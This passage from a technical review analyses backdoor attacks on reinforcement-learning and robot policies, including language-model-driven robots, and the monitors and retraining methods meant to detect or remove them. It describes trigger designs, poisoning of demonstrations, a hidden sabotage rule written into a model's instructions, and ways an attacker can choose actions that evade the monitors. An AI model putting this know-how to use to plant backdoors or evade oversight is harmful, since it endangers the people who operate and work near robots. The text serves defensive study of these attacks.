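If one episode in 10,000 contains the trigger, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 11,000 for half the alarms to be real. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes more than 32,000 clean episodes without an alarm.

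The low share of real alarms matters less if responding to an alarm takes little effort. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a human, who would have to take over in about one episode in 33. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot but not for a fleet of cars. The calculation also changes if an attacker presents the trigger deliberately, because the attacker then decides how often it appears.

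The monitor must also act quickly. Vyas and colleagues collected 3,219 samples from 1,000 triggered episodes. If each sample is one step with the cross in view, the monitor has about three steps on average to react before the agent reaches the lava or the episode moves on.

### Monitoring for unfamiliar behaviour

PolicyGuard scores every step separately and uses only the observations and actions, so it works without access to the network. It relies on a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives each prediction together with a measure of its uncertainty, the *posterior variance*. The variance is low near examples that the model has seen and high far from them. After a single exact example at distance *d*, it is the following share of its initial value:

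$$1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$$

The length ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. At ℓ/2 from the example, the variance is 22% of its initial value, and at 2ℓ it is 98%.

Guo and Huang run the suspect policy for 20,000 episodes in a clean environment and fit the model to the recorded steps. A recurrent network first summarises each step together with what came before it, so the score depends on recent history. The model takes complete episodes as input, but during deployment the current episode is unfinished. The program therefore completes it with endings from at least 64 recorded episodes, calculates the variance for each version and averages the middle half of the results.

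The reported probability that a triggered step scores higher than a clean one averaged 0.856 when the trigger was a small patch in three Atari games and 0.859 when it was an opponent's moves in four contests. Against Q-Incept, the attack that keeps rewards in the normal range, the monitor caught 75% to 80% of triggered steps and raised false alarms on about 10% of clean ones, or about 20 in a 200-step episode. If one step in 10,000 contained the trigger, only about one alarm in 1,300 would be real.

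Guo and Huang did not test rare states in single-player environments, and their theory suggests a problem there. They prove that, given enough recorded episodes, the variance shrinks to zero for any behaviour that is part of normal operation. A rare trigger is part of normal operation, so the recordings may contain the target behaviour. The warehouse robot would have a 93% chance of reaching the north-west corner at least once in 20,000 episodes, and the model could then learn that pushing against the wall there is normal.

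A trigger that occurs once in a million episodes would be missing from 98% of such recordings. Because the variance measures how unfamiliar a step is, the monitor would probably raise an alarm when the trigger appeared, but also in every harmless situation that is equally unfamiliar.

Guo and Huang also tested an attacker who knows about the monitor. In two contests, they chose target actions close enough to normal ones that the variance stayed at its usual level. The backdoor did not work until they had poisoned more than 40% of the data, and by then normal performance had dropped and the variance had risen. An attacker who needs only one slightly wrong action at a critical moment might succeed more easily than one who must make the agent lose a whole contest.

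### Monitoring the choice of actions

In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu and colleagues ignore the state and look only at the probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions. From clean runs, they calculate the mean μ<sub>k</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>k</sub> of the probability of each action *k*. The *behavioural drift score* at step *t* measures how far the current probabilities are from these means:

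$$\text{BDS}_t=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}\right)^2$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The method evaluates a whole run by combining the average score with the share of steps that have unusual scores. The alarm threshold is the value that 95% of clean runs stay below, so about 5% of clean runs cause a false alarm.

When no trigger is present, a backdoor can make these scores more or less spread out. Backdoored policies had more widely spread scores than clean ones in Atari games, but more concentrated scores in contests between robots.

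The step-by-step score can miss a backdoor, as the warehouse robot shows. The robot's clean policy moves east on 8/9 of all steps and south on the rest, so a move east scores 0.125 and a correct move south scores 8. If the target behaviour is "go north", the score is enormous, because the clean policy never goes north. But if the trigger is the top row and the target behaviour is "go east", the robot drives to the north-east corner and pushes against the wall until its moves run out, and every step scores 0.125, the lowest value possible in normal operation. These scores don't depend on how rare the trigger is. An attacker can avoid this monitor by choosing a common action that is wrong only in the triggered state.

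The published results are strong for the attacks that Yu and colleagues tried. In each Atari game, the detector had a greater than 0.90 probability of ranking a triggered case above a clean one. In the three contests, a version adapted to several agents caught 88% to 92% of triggered episodes while falsely flagging 1% of clean ones. If one episode in 10,000 contained the trigger, about one alarm in 110 would be real.

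Yu and colleagues tested triggers that were image patches, a patch that moved around the four corners of the screen, opponents' moves, and sequences of teammates' actions. The last two can arise without anyone altering an observation, but the researchers presented them deliberately and did not measure how rare they are. None of the tests used a naturally rare state in a single-player task.

BehaviorGuard also tries to correct the policy's actions. After five suspicious steps in a row, it replaces the policy's action half the time with the most common action at the same step number in clean runs. With the trigger present, this raised the Breakout score from 33 to 518. But waiting five steps is too slow to stop a target behaviour that finishes in three, as in the lava grid. The replacement action may also be wrong if the current episode has taken a different course from the clean runs.

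### Why ordinary retraining can miss the trigger

A user who suspects a backdoor might simply train the policy further on the normal task. The usual policy-gradient update shows why this may not help:

$$\nabla J(\pi)\;\propto\;\sum_{s}d^{\pi}(s)\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here *A*<sup>π</sup>(*s*, *a*) is the advantage of action *a*, and *d*<sup>π</sup>(*s*) is the visitation distribution. Each state influences training in proportion to how often the policy visits it. An unreachable trigger state is never visited, so it contributes nothing to the update. The hidden response never lowers the policy's reward, because the policy never produces it.

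Retraining provides some correction for a rare trigger, and more if the target behaviour traps the agent. In a million steps of retraining, the backdoored warehouse robot would reach the north-west corner about 27 times and push against the wall for up to 96 steps each time, giving it up to about 2,600 steps of experience in which "go north" leads to a bad result. The policy would still have to try another action occasionally to learn that it is better. The nine-square wall pattern would appear an average of 0.5 times in 100 million frames of retraining.

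Retraining can also change the response to a trigger indirectly, because all states share the same weights. Let *g*(*s*) be the direction in which the weights have to move to change the policy's output in state *s*. An update on an ordinary state *s* with step size η changes the output in the trigger state *s*\* by approximately:

$$\eta\;g(s^{*})^{\top}g(s)$$

If the two directions are perpendicular, the product is zero and training on *s* does not change the backdoor. If they are aligned, training on *s* changes the policy's behaviour in both states, but it may either strengthen or weaken the target behaviour.

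Ma and colleagues measured these directions for 64 states, one of which contained the trigger. In the example they present as typical, the trigger's direction was nearly perpendicular to those of the ordinary states. Spectral normalization, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input, made the directions almost parallel. Ma and colleagues also found that backdoors depend on relatively few large weights, which makes them fragile. When the attacker tampered with a finished policy, clipping large weights lowered the attack success rate by an average of 17% but also lowered normal performance by 20%.

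This is only indirect evidence about retraining, because Ma and colleagues applied these techniques while the attacker was planting the backdoor and did not retrain the policies afterwards. The perpendicular directions suggest that a backdoor could survive retraining on ordinary states. However, its dependence on few weights suggests that a suitable disturbance could destroy it.

### Results of retraining and removal

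Retraining has had mixed results in direct tests. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoors in *BACKDOORL* but did not reliably remove them, and Yu and colleagues later found the same in a wider comparison. The table's first results column shows performance without a trigger or a defence, and the other columns show performance with the trigger present. Atari results are scores and contest results are win rates.

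| Task | No trigger, no defence | No defence | Ordinary retraining | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 | 309.0 | 570.9 | 517.8 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 114.1 | 752.0 | 951.5 | 783.2 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 27.7% | 47.2% | 47.8% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 27.8% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
| Run to Goal, four legs | 49.9% | 18.8% | 37.4% | 45.2% | 49.7% |

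Retraining recovered all of the lost score in Space Invaders, two thirds of it in Breakout and almost none in Pong, where it also reduced the score without the trigger from 16.9 to 7.1. In the three contests, it recovered between 31% and 70% of the lost win rate. Yu and colleagues do not say whether the trigger appeared during retraining. If it did, retraining directly corrected the policy's response to the trigger, which a user with a clean environment could not do.

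SHINE, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2024, first reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the policy to ignore it, so it corrects the backdoor directly, which ordinary retraining does not. It did well in the comparison above, but took 6.75 hours in Yu and colleagues' timing test, compared with 35 minutes for BehaviorGuard. SHINE recovered only 72% of the lost performance against an attack that keeps rewards within normal limits, and 88% against the patch that moves around the screen.

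Other researchers disagree about how well SHINE works. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce its published Atari results, even with the official code and advice from its first author. Guo and Huang found that it distinguished triggered from clean steps fairly well, scoring 0.819 for patches and 0.796 for opponents' moves, but only after seeing a complete episode. All these comparisons come from researchers presenting competing methods, and none used a naturally rare state as the trigger. Chen and colleagues describe SHINE as designed for environments that contain the trigger, so if the trigger is rare, a user might have to wait a long time for it to appear before SHINE could reconstruct it.

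After a successful search, PolicyCleanse can also correct the policy. It works out better actions for the moments in which the suspect policy failed, then trains the policy to imitate those actions along with normal games. The corrected policies' win rate against the trigger was at least 3 percentage points higher than that of policies that had received only *BACKDOORL*'s fine-tuning.

Plan2Cleanse leaves the policy unchanged and plans a new action whenever the opponent makes a move close to a trigger it has found. In the two-legged race, this raised the win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean policy won 47.0%, so some of the improvement probably comes from planning ahead rather than from disabling the backdoor. A rare trigger state that the search missed would still activate the backdoor.

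## Robot policies triggered by the robot's physical state

The state a robot's policy receives includes measurements of the robot's own body, such as joint angles, the force on each foot and the tilt of the body. A trigger made from these measurements need not be visible to a camera. An early example of a trigger made from physical quantities was the one in the 2020 traffic controller, which used speeds and distances.

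An attacker can produce the trigger readings by moving the robot's body or by tampering with a sensor. *Angel or Demon*, by Ma and colleagues, assumes tampering. One of its triggers makes the sensor of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, report a body angle of 5. If the angle is in radians, that is about 286 degrees, and the robot would fall over long before reaching it. Another trigger makes the left leg of a simulated moon lander report no contact with the ground, which is the correct reading throughout a normal descent. Triggers based on the body's state can therefore range from unreachable to very common.

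### Copying demonstrations instead of earning rewards

Many recent robot policies do not learn by reinforcement learning. A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions, and outputs movements. It usually learns by *behaviour cloning*, which means imitating recorded demonstrations. Training minimises:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,\ell,s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid I,\ell,s)\big]$$

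Here *D* is the set of recordings, *I* the image, ℓ the instruction, *s* the joint positions and *a* the demonstrator's action. The loss is low when the policy gives the demonstrator's action a high probability.

This training uses no rewards, so the attacker changes the demonstrated actions instead. The target action therefore doesn't have to outweigh future rewards, the problem SleeperNets and Q-Incept were designed to solve. The two-piece function still describes the result, and how often normal operation reaches the trigger still matters.

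Of the robots discussed below, only the wheeled TurtleBot3 has a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The robot arms imitate demonstrations. One four-legged robot has a planner that learned from labelled examples, and another follows written instructions without extra training.

### A starting posture as the trigger

In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a robot arm's starting posture as the trigger. Their arm, the low-cost SO-101, has six joints, so six angles describe its posture. The trigger is the normal starting posture *s*<sub>0</sub> plus a small shift *t*. They looked for a shift that a network could learn but whose squared length ‖*t*‖² was small.

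Guo and colleagues inserted the trigger posture into 10% of the training data and reversed every demonstrated movement in that portion. Someone activates the backdoor by setting the arm to that posture before a task. They imagine this person as a maintenance technician, who has a legitimate reason to move the joints.

The experiments tested five kinds of policy on a physical robot arm. The tasks were moving a block to a bin, opening a drawer, pressing a button, inserting a peg and pushing a tennis ball. The table shows averages over the five tasks.

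| Policy | Clean policy succeeds | Backdoored policy succeeds, no trigger | Backdoored policy fails, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 82.6% | 81.3% | 95.7% |
| Diffusion Policy | 88.1% | 87.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolVLA | 91.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 98.3% | 96.1% | 95.2% |
| OpenVLA | 92.7% | 91.8% | 94.2% |

When the trigger was absent, the backdoor lowered the success rate by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Guo and colleagues report 100 trials per task, which cannot produce a rate such as 80.4%, so the figures are probably averages over several sets of trials that the paper does not describe.

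Two earlier attacks that use visible objects as triggers, TrojanRobot and BadVLA, succeeded in only 36% to 76% of cases on the same arm. In the LIBERO simulator, all three attacks performed about equally well. This fits Guo and colleagues' explanation that changes in lighting and viewpoint disrupt visual triggers in the real world but do not affect joint-angle readings.

### Whether the backdoor causes the failures

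Guo and colleagues count any failed task with the trigger present as a successful attack, but some of their simulated policies also failed often without the trigger. On LIBERO's long tasks, the backdoored ACT policy failed 51.7% of the time in normal operation, while the reported attack success rate was 45.7%. If both figures count failures in the same way, the trigger did not make the policy fail more often on these tasks.

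On the physical arm, the backdoored policies failed in about 11% of normal trials and 94% of triggered ones, so the trigger posture mattered. However, Guo and colleagues did not start a clean policy from the same posture, so some of the failures could come from a weakness that a clean policy would share. Kiourti and colleagues' definition of a backdoor excludes such weaknesses.

Some of these models often fail when the robot starts in a different pose, even without a backdoor. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the starting pose of simulated arms controlled by untampered policies. The success rate of π<sub>0</sub> fell from 94.2% to 6.6%, and that of OpenVLA from 76.5% to 4.1%. Some newer policies are less affected. A model tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded in 96.75% of standard tasks and 60.77% of those with a changed starting state, while the model in *ΔWAM* (2026)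 succeeded in 96.2% of tasks with a changed starting state. The shifts in *State Backdoor* may also be much smaller than those in these tests.

Other results suggest that the poisoned training does cause many of the failures. When Guo and colleagues replaced the reversed movements in the poisoned demonstrations with random ones, SmolVLA's failure rate with the trigger dropped from about 90% to about 71%. The content of the demonstrations should matter less if the posture alone caused the failures. They also tested whether the backdoor could mark ownership of training data. A test of the policy's responses to several candidate postures ranked the correct one first 97.3% of the time, though extensive further training gradually weakened the mark.

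*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) provides more direct evidence because it examines the policy's predicted actions instead of counting failed tasks. When the attack was reproduced on SmolVLA, the first predicted action was close to the attacker's target in 86% of triggered frames in a cube-sorting task and 74% in a pick-and-place task, compared with 1% of clean frames in each.

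However, these were single recorded frames, and Syeda and Elmahallawy gave the policy the trigger posture as input regardless of the arm's real position. A real arm leaves its starting posture as soon as it moves, so the backdoor has to cause harm early or keep working after the trigger has gone. SmolVLA plans 50 steps at a time, so one triggered reading could affect many steps of movement.

In the same experiments, the triggering posture looked ordinary, but the attacker's movements were so different from normal ones that an outlier detector examining the predicted actions flagged 96% to 98% of the triggered cases.

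### Unnoticed postures and unlikely postures

Guo and colleagues support their claim of stealth with the size of the shift and with photographs comparing an arm in the trigger posture to scenes that contain coloured objects as triggers. They did not ask observers to find the altered arm or measure how often normal use produces the trigger posture.

Their tests of defences do not answer the question either. They tried removing neurons, compressing the camera images and directing the network's visual attention to meaningful objects. These defences did not stop the attack, but they do not check the joint positions. An operator could compare the six joint angles with the expected starting posture before each task, or have the arm return to that posture automatically.

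A small shift in the robot's state makes the trigger harder to see but can make it more likely to occur by chance. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the stealth requirement in *State Backdoor* as staying close to the distribution of normal states. Small positioning errors are most likely to produce states close to normal.

Suppose one joint should start at 0 degrees, but its actual starting position varies from task to task, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The backdoor activates when the joint is within half a degree of the trigger angle. The table shows how often the backdoor would activate by accident.

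| Trigger angle | Accidental activation |
|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 1 start in 167 |
| 6 degrees | 1 start in 53 million |

Doubling the shift makes the trigger about 315,000 times rarer but easier to notice. An attacker who minimises the shift therefore makes the trigger more likely to occur by chance. Requiring all six joints to match would make the trigger rarer, provided that the network learned to respond only when all six match.

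The example also assumes that starts are independent, but a badly calibrated joint may have the same error at every start. If that error matches the trigger, the arm will misbehave in every task until someone corrects the calibration. The trigger's average frequency across many arms would not reveal this problem.

Combining a posture with another condition can reduce accidental activation, but only if the network learns to require both. Syeda and Elmahallawy trained SmolVLA to respond to a posture combined with a chequered pattern over the camera image. In the cube-sorting task, it responded to the complete trigger in 79% of frames and never to an incomplete one. In the pick-and-place task, it responded to the complete trigger in 43% of frames and to an incomplete one in 46%.

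Syeda and Elmahallawy also added code words to the robot's instructions. The posture activated the backdoor in about two thirds of frames when the instruction contained one code word, and in none when it contained another. Such a backdoor is unlikely to activate by accident, but the attacker needs access to both the instructions and the arm. They demonstrated the intended behaviour on a physical arm using a scripted program rather than a trained policy.

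### Foot contact as the trigger

*STEPTRIGGER* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) plants a backdoor in the policy of a simulated four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, which explores a room containing a green sphere and a blue cylinder that stands for a person. The trigger is the pattern of forces on the robot's feet when it crosses a dense patch of small stones or low spikes. The target behaviour is to walk towards the cylinder.

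The backdoor is in the planner, a vision-language model that chooses where the robot should go next. Separate software finds a path and moves the legs. Another program compares the forces on each foot with those produced by walking on a flat floor and marks unusual contact. The planner receives this information along with a map and a list of objects the robot has seen.

Unusual contact also occurs when the robot starts, stops, rubs against a wall or bumps into something, so Zhang and colleagues used negative training, as in the driving experiments. Of their 2,686 recorded examples, 1,251 came from normal exploration and 1,311 contained misleading contact. The correct destination was harmless in both groups. Only the remaining 124 examples came from the patch, and their correct destination was the cylinder.

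They then gave the trained planner 240 recorded situations and checked its choice in each:

| Situation | Planner chose to approach the "person" |
|---|---|
| Normal walking | 1 of 80 |
| Misleading contact | 6 of 80 |
| Contact with the patch | 61 of 80 |

The planner clearly distinguished the patch from other rough contact. But Zhang and colleagues do not report results for a clean planner, so the single error in normal walking could be an ordinary mistake. The paper also describes the test examples as held out, but the training set contained all 124 recorded patch examples, six times each, so it is unclear where the 80 used for testing came from.

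Zhang and colleagues point out that a robot makes several decisions while crossing the patch, so the chance of at least one attack should be higher than 61 in 80. Repeated decisions also make accidental activation more likely. If a planner makes 100 decisions in a run and each has an independent 1-in-80 chance of error, it will choose to approach the person at least once in 72% of runs. The true error rate is uncertain, since one error in 80 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.03% to 6.8%.

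The paper reports no attack success rate or accidental activation rate for complete runs. Zhang and colleagues let the robot walk through the simulated room, and in some runs it crossed the patch and turned towards the cylinder. But it did not cross the patch consistently, so they present these runs only as demonstrations. They have not tested the attack on a physical robot.

Building a reliable patch could also be difficult. If the stones are too sparse, the sensors may not register the pattern, and if they are too dense or too high, the robot may fall. The recorded examples also don't show how often the trigger would occur naturally, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately produced the collisions, sudden stops and patch crossings. A robot might cross similar ground every day on a building site but never in an office.

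### The robot's own moves as the trigger

*Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same university, used a sequence of the robot's own actions as the trigger. A language model controls a simulated four-legged robot that has to find its way out of a room. The attacker writes a hidden rule into the model's instructions that the robot must stop after it turns clockwise, steps right and then steps left.

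The attack succeeded in 269 of 270 trials. Without the trigger, the robot left the room within four minutes in 240 of 270 trials. Obidov and colleagues conclude that the backdoor does not interfere with normal use, but they did not test a controller without it. Some of the 30 failures could be accidental activations, because an activation would make the robot stop and the trial might then count as an ordinary failure to get out in time.

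Obidov and colleagues call the sequence rare but do not count how often it occurs. If the robot chose at random among six actions, any given series of three would come up about once in 216 steps. A robot heading for a door has little reason to step right and then left, but one stuck beside an obstacle might do so repeatedly. The experiment also did not test how easily an attacker could make the robot perform the sequence, since the researchers wrote it directly into the robot's record of past actions.

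### What an attacker can change on a real robot

The experiments by Huang and colleagues show how much harder a trigger can be to produce outside a simulator. Their TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, navigates with a camera and a laser scanner that measures distances in all directions. Its observation has two parts:

$$o_t=(x_t,\,s_t)$$

A printed patch on the floor changes the camera image *x*<sub>t</sub> but not the laser readings *s*<sub>t</sub>, so the same patch appears with different readings each time the robot approaches it.

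Huang and colleagues trained the policies in simulation and tested them on the physical robot. They used PPO to teach the user's task on ordinary observations, and supervised learning to make the policy output the attacker's chosen movements on triggered ones. The target behaviours were turning left, turning right, driving straight ahead and stopping.

| Attack on the PPO policy | Reaches the goal, no trigger | Shows the target behaviour, with trigger |
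|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 89.1% | 83.5% |

SleeperNets had reached a 100% success rate in simulated tasks. The drop shows that a high success rate in simulation may not carry over to a physical robot, but it can't be attributed to hardware alone because the tasks were also different.

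Huang and colleagues' method generates many versions of the patch during training, then uses one printed version on the floor. When they trained with a single fixed patch instead, the success rate fell from 83.5% to 43.4%. They attribute this to the laser readings, which the attacker cannot control. This is plausible, but varied patches also prepare a policy for changes in how the patch looks on camera. Training without artificial changes in brightness, size and angle lowered the success rate to 56.7%. Testing a camera-only policy would help separate the two causes.

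Adding a condition to a trigger makes accidental activation rarer, but it also makes the backdoor less useful to an attacker who cannot bring that condition about. Suppose a backdoor requires both the patch and a pattern of laser readings that occurs on one approach in 100, regardless of the camera image. Requiring the laser pattern makes accidental activation 100 times rarer, but an attacker who puts down the patch also succeeds in only one attempt in 100.

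A program can set a simulator's entire state, but a technician working with a physical arm can set the joint angles and may have no control over the objects on the table. A trigger based on the arm's posture therefore has to work in many different scenes, and the posture itself has to be rare.

### Rarity has not been measured

The table compares the four main studies. For Huang and colleagues, it gives the result for PPO.

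| Study | Trigger | Training | Tested on | Normal performance | Attack success | Natural frequency of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Starting joint position | Imitation | Physical arm and simulation | 89.1% on the physical arm (clean: 90.6%) | 93.6% on the physical arm, counted as failed tasks | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | Foot contact with a rough patch | Supervised learning | Simulation | 98.8% of choices harmless (no clean planner tested) | 76.3% of single decisions | Not measured |
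| Obidov and colleagues | Sequence of the robot's own moves | None, rule written into the instructions | Simulation | 88.9% (no clean controller tested) | 99.6% | Not measured |
| Huang and colleagues | Printed patch on the floor | Reinforcement learning, with direct training on triggered observations | Physical robot | 89.1% (clean: 91.1%) | 83.5% | Not measured |

Therefore, neither of the two studies with physical robots trained a reinforcement learning policy with a backdoor triggered by a naturally rare body state. The simulator attack by Rathbun and colleagues, which also worked on physical robots, used an added trigger too.

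*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes attacks on physical robotic arms that use ordinary workshop objects as triggers. In the best cases, the policy completed all ten normal trials and showed the target behaviour in all ten triggered ones. Because these objects are common, one would not look out of place on a workbench, but a worker could also activate the backdoor by accident by putting one there.

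It would be straightforward to measure how often an arm in ordinary use starts in a posture that triggers the backdoor. Researchers could record the joint angles at the start of each task and count how often they fall in the triggering range. If none of 30,000 independent starts did, the rate would be below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Foot contact is harder to assess because the planner also takes the map and nearby objects into account. Researchers would have to run the backdoored robot over ordinary floors, doormats and gravel and count how often it heads for a person. Zhang and colleagues leave measuring false activations over complete runs to future work.
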